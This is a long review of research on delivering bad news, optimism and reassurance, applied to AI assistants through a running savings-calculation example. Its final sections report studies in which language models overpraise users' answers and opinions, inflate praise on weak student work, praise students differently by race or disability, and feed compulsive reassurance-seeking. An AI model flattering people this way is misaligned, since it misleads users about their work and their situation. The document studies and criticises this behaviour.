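People often end conversations about bad news by turning to something better. Gail Jefferson found that people talking about their troubles often finish with an optimistic remark about how things will turn out. She also described how speakers move away from a trouble gradually, connecting each remark to the one before. Elizabeth Holt found people looking on the bright side even in conversations that announced a death.

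Anderson, Stone and colleagues analysed 20 recorded conversations in which experienced clinicians at a British hospice told relatives and friends that a patient would probably die within hours or days (*Transitioning out of prognostic talk in discussions with families of hospice patients*, 2021). In 11, the family acknowledged the prognosis, the clinician described what staff would do to keep the patient comfortable, and the family agreed. In eight others, the family first raised a question or worry, which the clinician dealt with before turning to what staff or the family could do.

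The clinicians' wording became more confident when they changed the subject. In one conversation, a doctor used "think" and "probably" when estimating how long the patient had left, but "definitely" when talking about avoiding pain. The doctor was more certain about avoiding pain, so the change in tone was justified.

In the remaining conversation, the doctor gave no assurances. A family friend had acknowledged that the patient had only days left, and after a long silence the doctor offered to let the friend stay in the room for a while and began to end the conversation. A consultant who had mostly been observing then promised that the team would make sure the patient settled. Anderson and colleagues take this as evidence that ending without some assurance is unusual, at least in this hospice.

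An optimistic turn can also cut short discussion of the bad news. *Creating space to discuss end-of-life issues in cancer care* (Cortez, Maynard and Campbell, 2019) examines whole visits to cancer clinics. According to Anderson and colleagues, an oncologist in that study moved from scan results to treatment options much as the hospice clinicians did, but did so instead of discussing the prognosis. *Communication patterns in decision-making consultations* describes oncologists who softened bad news with phrases like "tiny gland" or followed it with a change of subject. In some of these consultations, patients later asked questions about the news, which suggests that they had only just taken it in.

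The optimism in the clinics may well have been sincere, and the treatments were presumably real. It differed from the reassurance in the hospice conversations mainly in its timing. In most of the hospice conversations, the family had shown they understood before the clinician moved on, and the assurances often answered worries the family had already raised. A fair test of an optimistic ending is whether the person could now repeat the bad news accurately.

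Assistants have a particular problem because a written reply arrives all at once. If it contains both the bad news and the consolation, the consolation comes before the user has had a chance to respond to the news. An assistant could keep the optimistic part short and practical, or save it until the user has replied.

### Letters, mixed news and failed exams

Textbooks on business writing traditionally advised opening a refusal with a buffer, a neutral or pleasant sentence that delays the bad news. Kitty Locker tested this advice in experiments published in 1999, in which students read letters refusing them credit or a place at graduate school. The buffers made no significant difference to how the students reacted, and endings that tried hard to win back their goodwill did more harm than good. The refusals were imaginary, so real applicants might react differently. But if buffers don't help,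 opening an AI assistant's reply with "Great question!" probably adds little when the answer contains bad news.

Angela Legg and Kate Sweeny found in experiments with college students that people who are about to receive both good and bad news mostly want the bad news first, while the people giving it tend to prefer starting with the good. Hearing the bad news first left recipients less worried but also less motivated to change their behaviour. The best order therefore depends on what you want the recipient to do, as Newman (2013) reports in *Good News or Bad News*. The Association for Psychological Science's *GM and the Science of Burying Bad News* applies this research to companies, where people who have to disclose bad news tend to do so in confusing and counterproductive ways.

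For the savings question, giving the date first and something comforting last would probably leave the user calmer, but a calmer user may also be less inclined to cut their monthly withdrawals. Ending with a specific change the user could make might avoid some of this problem, although the experiments didn't test that.

Teachers also have to deliver bad news. Mills, ten Cate and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad News to Learners*, concluded that most of SPIKES would also work for telling medical students and trainees that they had failed an assessment. Asking for the learner's view first may matter even more than it does with patients, because medical learners are generally poor at judging their own performance.

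The invitation step transfers less well. A patient can ask the doctor to tell a relative instead, but students who have failed need to know the details in order to improve. They can still have some say in how they hear the news, for example by bringing an adviser. Students are also more likely than patients to feel ashamed, because they see the result as a judgement of themselves, and they may blame the teacher, who often assessed them. An assistant that criticises someone's essay is in a similar position, since it both assesses the work and delivers the assessment.

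A reassuring statement can be true and still be badly timed. Mills and colleagues note that students' distress often fades with time and that they come to see the failure as less important, but advise teachers not to tell them this during the conversation. The knowledge is meant to make the teacher less anxious about upsetting the student.

### How good is the evidence?

The evidence for SPIKES is weaker than its popularity suggests. Baile and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't derived it entirely from data and didn't yet know whether patients would find it useful. They tested workshops for cancer doctors, who rated their confidence in 16 skills before and after. Senior doctors became significantly more confident in 15 of the skills and trainees in 13, but this doesn't show that either group got better at delivering bad news.

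Later research leaves much the same gap. *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists* (Ernstmann, Nakata and colleagues, 2021) summarises reviews of communication training in cancer care. Training can improve doctors' skills, attitudes and confidence, but the reviews found inconsistent effects on what patients report in the medium and long term. Mills and colleagues are more positive, citing a systematic review in which clinicians who learned SPIKES had better outcomes and more confidence. Ciccarese and colleagues cite studies in which patients were more satisfied and less distressed when they were given the news with empathy and without hurry, but acknowledge that protocols like SPIKES rest mainly on expert opinion.

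Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. *Understanding delivery of bad news in the emergency department*, a review, calls for studies of training to measure how clinicians communicate and how patients and relatives fare, not only how confident clinicians feel. Koch and Seifart (2024), in *Rethinking parameters of "success" in breaking bad news conversations from patient's perspective*, argue that patient satisfaction is too crude a measure for such a complex conversation. A patient might be satisfied with a doctor who left them with false hope, at least for a while. Separate research examines whether optimism and reassurance benefit the recipient.

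The recordings show what competent speakers normally do, which is useful for judging whether a reply sounds odd, but they don't show that patients or families do better as a result. The hospice study also involved only five clinicians.

When Ernstmann and colleagues described their training programme to 22 German cancer patients, the patients rated learning SPIKES as important, but some worried that a strict protocol would be hard to follow and would distance doctors from patients. One said it would be frightening to be asked how they wanted to be informed, because the doctor might then answer only what they asked, and they couldn't judge what was important. Some also doubted that expressing empathy always helps. The patients were reacting to descriptions of a course, not to doctors who had taken it, so their comments are better evidence of what people fear from a protocol than of its effects.

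Preferences also vary between places. A patient interviewed for *Patients' preferences for delivering bad news in palliative care in Ethiopia* wanted the doctor to talk about general things first and approach the diagnosis in a "roundabout manner". Someone who values directness might see that as stalling.

Baile and colleagues intended SPIKES to be flexible rather than a rigid recipe for everyone. An assistant that went through all six steps whenever somebody asked about money would replace one template with another, and templated empathy is already a problem in language models. The more useful lessons are to find out what the person expects, state the news clearly, and respond to the feelings they show.

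### What carries over to a text chat

Doctors and assistants work under different conditions, so some steps transfer better than others.

| Step | Does it carry over? | What an assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Barely | It can't provide privacy or company, but it can keep the reply uncluttered |
| Perception | Yes, though asking takes up a message | Look for expectations in the user's message, and ask if they would change the answer |
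| Invitation | Partly | Treat a direct question as a request for the answer, and offer further detail |
| Knowledge | Yes | Use plain words, put the main fact early, and warn the reader if the news is serious |
| Emotions | Only once the user has expressed some | Respond to what the user wrote, and ask if it is unclear |
| Strategy and summary | Yes | Offer a realistic next step, which the user can reread later |

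The emotions step suffers most in text. A doctor can see tears and leave a silence, but an assistant sees only what the user types. McCollom and Tsang note that even video calls hide some nonverbal cues, and they suggest compensating with deliberate pauses and expressive movements, which aren't possible in text. *Delivering Bad or Life-Altering News* (Berkey, Wiedemer and Vithalani, 2018) reports that patients prefer to hear such news in person and with the doctor's full attention. For news that grave, an assistant could reasonably ask whether the user has someone to talk to, though it shouldn't use the question to avoid answering.

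One advantage of text is that people can return to it. Mills and colleagues recommend giving learners a written summary because learners are often unsure what to do next. But they also report that many learners feel depersonalised when they get the news itself through a form letter, so a written message still needs to be about the person who receives it.

Following the steps that carry over, an assistant might answer the savings question like this:

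> At €1,000 a month, your €84,000 would last about seven years, leaving out interest and inflation. You'd be 73 when it ran out, and many people live well past that. Is that sooner than you expected, and will you also have a pension? If the money has to last longer, €500 a month would last until you're 80.

The reply gives the figure before asking about expectations, which reverses the order in SPIKES. The user asked for a simple calculation, so having to answer questions first would irritate them and might alarm them. The reply leaves out "I'm sorry" because the situation is only mildly concerning, and may not be concerning at all once the pension is counted. It ends with something the user can change and doesn't comment on their feelings.

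The next message should depend on their answer. Suppose they write that they had been counting on 15 years and feel sick about it. Now that they have expressed an emotion, the assistant can offer brief sympathy without changing the figure: "That's a nasty surprise, and I can see why you're upset. Seven years is right at that rate, but you have time to change the plan. Shall we start with what else you'll have coming in?"

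The opening should also depend on the amount. A short warning such as "I'm afraid this won't stretch very far" would suit €24,000, but €480,000 needs no warning because it isn't bad news.

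## Do optimism and reassurance help the person who receives them?

Patients tend to like optimistic doctors, but there is much less evidence that optimism makes them better informed or healthier. Sympathy that acknowledges how someone feels usually helps, but telling people to look on the bright side can alienate them, and frequent reassurance can keep an anxious person anxious. Most of this research studies people comforting other people, often in clinics, so it applies to AI assistants mainly by analogy.

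### Patients prefer optimistic doctors

Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, ran a randomised trial with 100 patients who had advanced cancer. Each patient watched two four-minute videos in which an actor playing a doctor talked to an actress playing a patient. The fictional patient had already had several kinds of chemotherapy and was in poor condition, so she was a bad candidate for more. In one video the doctor told her explicitly that there were no further treatments. In the other he said vaguely that she might have more treatment in future if her condition improved. Both scripts contained five empathic statements, and the same actors performed both with the same body language.

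The patients rated each doctor's compassion on a scale from 0 (best) to 50 (worst). For the first video they saw, the median rating was 19 for the more optimistic doctor and 26 for the less optimistic one. After seeing both, 57 patients preferred the more optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the other and 21 had no preference. More patients also rated the more optimistic doctor as trustworthy (63, compared with 39 for the less optimistic one).

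Because both doctors were equally warm, the patients seem to have inferred compassion from the better news. This is a problem for anyone who judges an assistant by asking people how caring its replies sound, because false hope could raise the score.

The order of the videos mattered about as much as the message. Patients gave a median rating of 14 to whichever doctor they saw second and 23 to whichever they saw first. The researchers randomised the order, so it can't explain the preference for optimism, but its effect suggests these ratings are easy to shift. The patients were also judging somebody else's doctor, and most had heard a lot of bad news themselves. People with a new diagnosis, or a doctor they had trusted for years, might react differently.

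*The effect of message content and clinical outcome on patients' perceptions*, by Tanco, Azhar and colleagues, then tested whether a bad outcome would change patients' minds. The study showed 128 patients with advanced cancer a more optimistic or a less optimistic doctor, then a description of the doctor's patient getting worse. Ratings of compassion hardly changed. Participants became slightly less willing to choose the more optimistic doctor for themselves or their families, but their overall impression of both doctors fell, so having been right did little to improve their view of the less optimistic one.

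### High ratings and false hopes

A patient can think highly of a doctor's communication and still misunderstand the treatment. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, analysed survey answers from 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread at diagnosis. Chemotherapy can give such patients extra weeks or months and may relieve symptoms, but it doesn't cure them. When interviewers asked how likely a cure was, 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the colorectal cancer patients did not answer "not at all likely".

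The mistake was more common among patients who rated their doctors' communication highly:

| Rating of doctors' communication (out of 100) | Mistaken about a cure, lung cancer | Mistaken about a cure, colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 61% | 72% |
| 80–99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

Weeks and colleagues found that the odds of a mistaken answer were 1.9 times as high among patients who gave their doctor's communication a perfect score as among those who gave it less than 80, after adjusting for race, type of cancer and other factors. They suggest that patients think doctors communicate better when the doctors are more optimistic about chemotherapy.

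That would fit the video trial, but nobody recorded the consultations, so the survey can't confirm it. Hopeful people may simply give their doctors high ratings and also overestimate their own chances. One survey item was whether doctors gave as much information as the patient wanted, so a patient who wanted very little, and got it, could give full marks. Weeks and colleagues also acknowledge that some patients may have sounded more optimistic to the interviewer than they felt.

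If the beliefs were sincere, they could easily have affected decisions. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients with advanced cancer would accept toxic treatment for even a 1% chance of a cure, but not for a substantially longer life without a cure. *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity* reports the same misunderstanding in Spain, where 74% of patients with advanced cancer had an inaccurate idea of whether treatment could cure them.

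Doctors can still make hopeful remarks. Robinson (2008) found no direct effect of optimistic information, and suggests that doctors emphasise the hopeful parts of a prognosis as long as they also state the pessimistic parts clearly. The optimistic video was a problem because it replaced the bad news with vague talk of future treatments.

### Comfort and explanation

Whether patients get better may depend on the type of reassurance they receive. Affective reassurance is meant to make people feel better through tone and comfort, and cognitive reassurance through explanation and information. For example, "Try not to worry about your savings" is affective, while "At €500 a month, they'd last until you're 80" is cognitive.

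In 1998, the psychologists Coia and Morley proposed a model that distinguishes comfort from explanation. They argued that comfort works quickly but wears off when the problem returns, because the patient has learned nothing that helps them deal with it. In their model, explanation takes longer but leaves the patient with a better understanding. They also thought that comfort could interfere with explanation, since a patient who already feels soothed has less reason to concentrate on the details.

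Pincus, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care*, looked for evidence that reassurance helps patients whose symptoms often have no clear cause, such as those with back pain. From 16,059 abstracts, they found 16 studies that had measured both cognitive and affective reassurance and followed what happened to patients. The studies differed too much to calculate an average effect, so the table counts studies instead. Enablement means feeling able to understand and cope with an illness.

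| | Affective reassurance | Cognitive reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the consultation | More satisfaction and enablement in three studies, less satisfaction and more concern in two, no link with satisfaction in one | Better results in eight studies, no link with satisfaction in one |
| At follow-up | Worse symptoms or less improvement in three studies | Improved symptoms in seven studies, no link with recovery in two |

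Doctors may give more comfort to patients who seem worse off, and those patients would probably have recovered more slowly anyway. A link between comfort and worse outcomes therefore doesn't prove that comfort is useless or harmful. Pincus and colleagues considered this explanation. Of the three studies with worse outcomes, two adjusted for how ill the patients were at the start, and the third found no link between initial pain and how the doctor or patient communicated. That makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a doctor can notice that a patient is struggling in ways that a questionnaire doesn't measure.

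A later study by some of the same researchers, *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes* (Holt, Mansell and colleagues, 2017), found nearly the opposite. The researchers surveyed 318 British patients about a recent consultation for back pain, and 142 answered again three months later. Patients whose doctors had told them that everything would be fine reported slightly less pain at follow-up. Those who had received more explanation reported more pain, which the researchers hadn't expected.

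Holt and colleagues suggest that doctors may have spent more time explaining things to patients with complicated problems, who would recover slowly. This is plausible, but a defender of comfort would use the same kind of argument against the earlier review, and anyone who accepts it here should consider it there too. Either way, reassurance of all kinds explained only 1% to 8% of the differences between patients at three months, compared with 69% of the differences in satisfaction.

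The study also raised the possibility that generic reassurance helps some people and hurts others. Patients who heard more of it were less depressed three months later if they had few psychological risk factors, such as anxiety or a tendency to expect the worst, but more depressed if they had several. The researchers wonder whether the reassurance came to seem false when the pain persisted. However, the pattern disappeared when they filled in missing answers with statistical estimates, so it's best treated as a hypothesis.

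The evidence therefore best supports the first half of the inference, that people like reassurance. Tanco and colleagues randomised the message but measured only what patients thought of the doctors. The studies that measured understanding and recovery were observational, and they conflict. Settling the question would require a trial that randomises reassurance and then measures what patients understood and how they were doing months later.

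Patients may want both comfort and explanation. In the interview study *Exploring patient views of empathic optimistic communication*, people with osteoarthritis liked an optimistic message when it came with an explanation of their own symptoms and why the proposed treatment should help.

### Cheering up people with low self-esteem

Some people don't want to hear the bright side. In 2014 the psychologist Denise Marigold and her colleagues studied how people with high and low self-esteem respond to two kinds of support. Positive reframing means presenting a bad event as less serious or even useful, and negative validation means agreeing that it's bad. The New York Times' *When Negativity Is What We Need* gives "at least you learned something" as an example of reframing and "that really sucks" as an example of validation.

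People with low self-esteem tended to reject positive reframing in research that covered six scenarios and about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to Truthdig's *Don't Try to Cheer Me Up, Man*. Marigold explained that they feel misunderstood, as if the other person doesn't accept their feelings. Medical Xpress' *Not everyone wants cheering up, new study suggests* (2014) adds that people with low self-esteem want those close to them to see them as they see themselves, so a friend's flattering view feels wrong.

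Whether a comforting thought helps may also depend on who thinks of it. People can often make themselves feel better by deciding that a setback wasn't so important, but the same thought can be dismissive when it comes from someone else. In an experiment described in *The Boundaries of Minimization as a Technique for Improving Affect* (2014), participants experienced a threat to their self-image, and having somebody else play it down didn't relieve their bad feelings.

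This is a problem for assistants that point out a positive side by default. An assistant rarely knows how a user sees themselves, and the people most likely to resist cheering up may be the ones who most often seem to need it. But always agreeing that everything is terrible would be an equally crude rule. Friends have the advantage of knowing each other, and these studies don't show how people would react to the same remarks from software.

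### Comfort that acknowledges the feeling

Research on comforting gives a clearer picture of when warmth helps. Much of it builds on the work of Brant Burleson, a communication scholar who ranked supportive messages by how person-centred they are. A highly person-centred message acknowledges the other person's feelings, treats them as understandable and helps the person talk about them. A message low on the scale denies the feelings or criticises the person for having them. An assistant could reply in any of these ways to the 66-year-old who had been counting on 15 years and feels sick about getting only seven:

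| Person-centredness | Reply |
|---|---|
| Low | "There's no point getting upset. Plenty of people your age have no savings at all." |
| Middling | "I'm sorry, that's a shame. Still, seven years is a long time." |
| High | "You'd planned on 15 years, so it makes sense that this has shaken you. What worries you most about it?" |

High and Dillard combined 23 studies and found that more person-centred messages were more effective. Their actual effects were positive, but the link was stronger for how effective people thought the messages were, so opinions probably overstate the benefit here too. The link was also weaker in studies that used a confederate, someone working with the researchers.

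This need not contradict the review by Pincus and colleagues, which linked affective reassurance with slower recovery. Their category included both empathy and generic remarks like "I don't think you should worry", which Burleson's scheme would rate very differently. The outcomes also differ. A kind remark can make someone feel better that day without improving their back pain months later. When Holt and colleagues measured satisfaction separately from pain and disability, patients whose doctors had shown a genuine interest in them were more satisfied, but their pain and disability at three months were no better.

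An assistant can write a person-centred message only if the person has shown a feeling to respond to, and the user in the original savings question hadn't shown one.

### When people keep asking

Telling a worried person not to worry may not work for long. *'No need to worry'*, a study of how general practitioners reassure patients, cites earlier research in which reassuring statements, for example about normal test results, had no effect on anxiety, reduced it only for a while, or increased it. Patients who are already very anxious often overestimate the chance that something is physically wrong, and a simple statement to the contrary doesn't persuade them.

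For some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), asking for reassurance becomes a compulsion, like repeatedly checking a lock. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* explains why the habit is hard to break. An answer makes the feared event seem less likely and passes some of the responsibility for preventing it to whoever answered. The person who asked feels better, but the doubt comes back. Asking also keeps them from learning that nothing bad would have happened if they hadn't asked.

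If the 66-year-old had an obsessive fear of poverty, they might ask an assistant every evening to confirm that the money will last seven years. The first answer would give them information. By the tenth evening, they would already know the figure and be asking for relief from the fear. Each answer would provide that relief, making them more likely to ask again.

Switching from comfort to explanation doesn't solve this. In *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, Wang (2026) draws on clinical research to argue that uncertainty itself, rather than a lack of information, often drives the questions. A careful account of inflation and interest rates might be just what an ordinary user needs, but for this user, on the tenth evening, it would serve as reassurance in the same way as "you'll be fine".

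The theory is well established, but some of the evidence is indirect. People with OCD who seek reassurance have more severe obsessions than those who don't, but severe obsessions could be the reason they seek it. Wang also cites research in which people's anxiety and reassurance-seeking rose and fell together from day to day, and an experiment in which a greater sense of responsibility led people to seek more reassurance. These findings are better evidence of why people seek reassurance than of how receiving it affects them over time.

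### Chatbots as a source of reassurance

Friends and relatives eventually get tired of answering the same question, which interrupts the cycle of reassurance-seeking, but chatbots don't get tired. Clinicians call it accommodation when a family goes along with someone's compulsions, and *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* argues that a chatbot's speed, patience and agreeableness let it play a similar role.

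Wang describes research by Barkhuff on an online OCD community, where people called general-purpose chatbots "Reassurance Robots" and reported that the chatbots had become part of their compulsive routines. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) argue that chatbots can reinforce reassurance-seeking, avoidance and a compulsive need to know. Community posts can't show how many users have these problems, or whether their symptoms would have been milder without a chatbot.

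Wang tested four models on Reddit posts from people seeking reassurance about subjects such as their health, careers and relationships. All four commonly gave replies likely to encourage more reassurance-seeking. The two open models, Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen-3.6-27B, more often offered immediate and confident reassurance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often set some limits, but frequently kept the user talking as though more reasoning might settle the matter. The study is a bachelor's thesis, and companies have since released newer models. Wang scored the replies against a theory of what maintains anxiety and did not track whether anyone became more anxious.

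Therapists don't yet have a tested way to deal with the problem. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* recommends that they routinely ask patients about AI use, just as they ask whether relatives accommodate the compulsions. It proposes six strategies for evaluation, including teaching patients how the cycle works, monitoring their chatbot use and training them to tolerate distress.

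An assistant has a harder task than a therapist because it usually can't tell a compulsion from an ordinary second question. Somebody who asks twice about their savings may have misread the first answer or remembered a pension. Refusing to answer would be unkind and usually pointless. It seems more sensible to repeat the figure briefly, say that nothing has changed since the last time, and ask what prompted the question. If the user replies that they know the answer but can't bear the doubt, another confident answer probably won't help for long, and the assistant could tell them so and suggest talking to a therapist about the checking.

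## How often do assistants get the tone wrong?

Four models released by mid-2026 overpraised users in 12% to 32% of replies in tests where users offered their own answer or opinion. This is the closest figure to an overall rate, and it covers only praise. Models also offer sympathy and reassurance very often, and in much the same way each time, but there is less evidence on how often the situation warrants them.

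Most of the studies tested emotional support, typically by giving a model posts from people who were grieving, stressed or having trouble with a partner, so some sympathy was appropriate. They included few ordinary questions like the one about savings, where it would be easiest to spot an assistant comforting someone who isn't upset. Most of the studies also looked for too much warmth and didn't count replies that were too flat, so they can show that assistants are often too positive, but not that they are too positive more often than too flat.

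### Praise for answers and opinions

The 12% to 32% range comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure of excess praise. Their users had a stated or implied identity, such as engineer or teacher, and gave the model something to respond to. Some solved problems in arithmetic, chemistry or economics. Others reasoned about a moral question or offered a sentence that sounded deep but meant very little.

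Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised users in 12.0% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 15.1%. Two models with public parameters did so about twice as often, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% of replies and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%.

The rate of excessive praise depended more on the subject than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 0.3% of chemistry replies and 1.3% of economics replies, but in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning. On moral reasoning, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. One likely reason is that a chemistry answer can simply be marked right or wrong, while it is hard to prove that a moral argument didn't deserve a compliment. In one case, a therapist defended the morality of being a physician by saying little more than that being there seems better than walking away, and Claude called this "thoughtful and well-reasoned".

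The overall rates therefore depend heavily on the mix of tasks, and a test with more chemistry would have produced lower ones. The rates don't measure how often a typical user gets undeserved praise, but people who ask about a dilemma or a personal philosophy seem to get far more of it than people who ask about a calculation.

### Feedback on students' work

Teachers' comments are a useful comparison because teachers change their tone with the quality of the work. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, analysed feedback on 3,041 answers from real assessments of computer science students at a Spanish university. Instructors and three inexpensive models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini families had each marked every answer out of 10 and commented on it. The researchers measured tone with a program that scores the words in a text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

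| | Teachers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average tone, all answers | +0.14 | +0.37 to +0.40 |
| Average tone, answers that teachers graded 0–2 | −0.07 | +0.17 to +0.26 |
| Comments containing praise, all answers | 64% | 78–87% |
| Comments containing praise, answers that teachers graded 0–2 | 23% | 47–57% |

The models were less positive about the weakest answers than about answers in general, and they praised them less often. Zhao and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they describe the models' tone as uniformly positive, with little variation between grades. But the tone was still too positive overall. The models' average across all answers was close to the +0.45 that teachers averaged for the best answers, those graded 8 to 10.

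The models distinguished good answers from bad ones, and their marks correlated with the teachers' marks at about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. But their comments didn't convey how poor the weak answers were. On the weakest answers, teachers pointed out a misunderstanding 31.5% of the time and the models only 5% to 7% of the time. The models usually suggested improvements instead, which teachers rarely did.

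Teachers' tone isn't necessarily right, since a harsh comment can discourage a student who needs help. Scoring individual words is also a crude way to measure tone, especially in comments as short as the models', which averaged fewer than 30 words. But the gap in praise doesn't depend on the word-scoring program, and it seems unlikely that half of the worst answers deserved a compliment.

Tone can also change when it shouldn't. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) reports that models commenting on identical essays gave more praise and less constructive criticism when the student was described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled. The word "powerful" appeared only in feedback to Black students. These descriptions had no bearing on the quality of the essay, so a good assistant would have kept its evaluation the same.

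### A template for sympathy

Gueorguieva and colleagues compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people. In their first study, 27 people with a background in psychology wrote 290 replies to Reddit posts about problems such as relationships, work and mental health. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote 303 replies to the same posts. The second study took 1,000 new posts and compared the most popular comment of at least 100 words on each with 2,962 replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.

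The researchers divided each reply into phrases and labelled each phrase with one of ten tactics, seven of which appear in the template. The examples below are from an imagined reply to the 66-year-old who expected their savings to last 15 years and is upset to learn that they will last seven.

| Letter | Tactic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that." |
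| P | Paraphrasing | "You'd been counting on 15 years." |
| V | Validation | "It makes sense that you're upset." |
| E | Empowerment | "You'll get through this." |
| A | Advice | "You could withdraw €500 a month." |
| I | Information | "At that rate the money lasts until you're 80." |
| R | Reappraisal | "This is a chance to rethink your plans." |

The other three tactics are asking questions, offering personal help and self-disclosure, which means sharing an experience of one's own.

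A reply then becomes a string of letters, and the researchers could describe common sequences with a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text. The shortest version of their template is `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`, which reads from left to right:

- `^` marks the start of the reply.
- `X?` allows one emotional expression, which the reply can leave out.
- `[PV]+` requires at least one paraphrase or validation, and allows any number of them in any order.
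- `[XE]?` allows one emotional expression or one statement of empowerment.
- `[AIP]+` requires at least one piece of advice, information or paraphrasing, again in any number and order.

The first six examples in the table spell XPVEAI in order and match the whole pattern. The longest version of the template adds two more rounds of encouragement, each followed by more advice, information or paraphrasing. The next table shows how many replies matched this version or consisted entirely of a shorter one, and how much of each matching reply the template covered.

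| Writer | Replies that match | Average share of a matching reply covered |
|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | |
| People with a psychology background | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90% | 92% |
| **Second study** | | |
| Reddit users | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 60% | 81% |

The researchers developed the template by searching the replies in the first study, so it was bound to fit those well. The second study is a fairer test of the template because they didn't adjust it for those replies, and the match fell to between 60% and 83%. The first study is fairer for comparing models with people, though, because the researchers asked both for an empathic reply, whereas Reddit users write whatever they like. The models in the first study still followed the template about twice as often as people did.

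The template is also loose, because paraphrasing appears in both required parts. A reply that validates a feeling and then paraphrases the post matches the shortest version without offering any advice. A model that relies mainly on paraphrasing, validation, advice and information will match easily as long as it opens with paraphrasing or validation. So the finding largely reflects how models open their replies and which tactics they avoid.

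Some of that avoidance is reasonable. No model in the first study shared a personal experience, while 68% of the Reddit users in the second study did. An assistant has never been through a divorce or redundancy, and inventing one would be worse than being predictable. An assistant can honestly ask questions, but in the first study only 1% to 11% of replies, depending on the model, asked about the person's situation or feelings.

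In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) tried about twenty models while choosing which to use in an earlier experiment, and found that the models' replies all followed a similar template. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that sorts supportive replies into 15 counselling strategies, also found that models rely on a narrower set of strategies than people do.

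All the models in the template study are now fairly old. The researchers also told them to act as peer supporters and write an empathic reply of 100 to 150 words, so the study shows how models express sympathy when asked to, but not how often they do so unasked.

### Does the comfort depend on the message?

A more recent model does vary the comfort it offers, though it seldom leaves it out. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, first with no special instructions, then as a close friend and then as a therapist. Two other models then scored almost 9,000 replies for nine behaviours.

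Three of the behaviours soothed the person: validating their feelings, calming them down and affirming their worth or competence. Each appeared in 80% to 93% of replies. But the model soothed people who were venting moderately more than people who wanted advice, by 0.58 standard deviations. The researchers had removed posts that contained words like "vent" or "advice", so the model must have responded to something else in the posts.

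The model did adjust its comfort, mostly in strength and less in whether it offered any. The instructions had an effect of similar size. Telling the model to act as a therapist increased soothing by 0.48 standard deviations for the same posts.

Chi and colleagues also found that 18.6% of replies intensified the emotion in the conversation. This is one of the few figures on replies whose tone might be too negative, but it doesn't measure how many of them were mistaken, since a stronger reaction may be warranted when someone plays down something awful. The study also can't measure how often the model soothes people who don't need it, because all of the posts came from people who were venting or looking for help.

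In a voice conversation, an assistant can also respond to how the user sounds. *TASTE2* (2026), a report on a speech model, describes a test that changes only how the user says the same words. Models could detect the difference without adapting their reply. If the 66-year-old asked about the savings in a shaking voice, such a model might detect the shaking and still answer as if the voice were calm.

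### Misplaced positivity in mild and severe cases

Almajed and ALdayel tried to count replies with incongruent positivity. They took 366 posts about relationship tension or everyday advice, which they called mild concerns, and 379 from forums about stress and grief, which they called severe. For each post, they compared the highest-ranked human reply with a model's reply. Annotators marked replies as dismissive, minimising (which included offering generic advice) or unrealistic, and a reply could have more than one label.

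The model was Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, so the rates don't describe current assistants.

In severe cases, 15.4% of the model's replies were dismissive, compared with 7.0% of human replies. The model minimised severe concerns more often than mild ones (33.0% and 19.4%), while people minimised mild concerns more often than severe ones (56.8% and 26.8%). If those figures are right, the model's tone changed with the severity of the concern, but in the wrong direction. People were also much worse than this small model at taking mild concerns seriously.

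Some of the paper's other figures can't be right. In severe cases, the model's rates for the three faults add up to 48.9%, so at least 51.1% of its replies must have had none, but the paper reports 20.0%. The paper also reports that 56.8% of human replies to mild concerns were minimising and 64.2% had no fault, which adds up to 121%. The share of human replies to severe concerns that had no fault is 76.1% in the text but 64.2% in an appendix.

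Some of the numbers may be attached to the wrong groups. The paper reports that 51.0% of the model's replies to mild concerns were fault-free, but that is almost exactly the share implied by its fault rates for severe concerns. It is safest to ignore the fault-free figures and treat the rates for individual faults as rough.

Almajed and ALdayel's abstract emphasises that models are prone to unrealistic positivity, particularly when the stakes are high. But in severe cases, only about 0.5% of the model's replies were classed as unrealistic positivity, or roughly two out of 379, and the human rate was the same. In mild cases, the rate was 2.1% for the model and 1.1% for people. The abstract seems to use "unrealistic" loosely, to include dismissing and minimising. The study mostly found the model playing troubles down, and very rarely promising that everything would magically work out.

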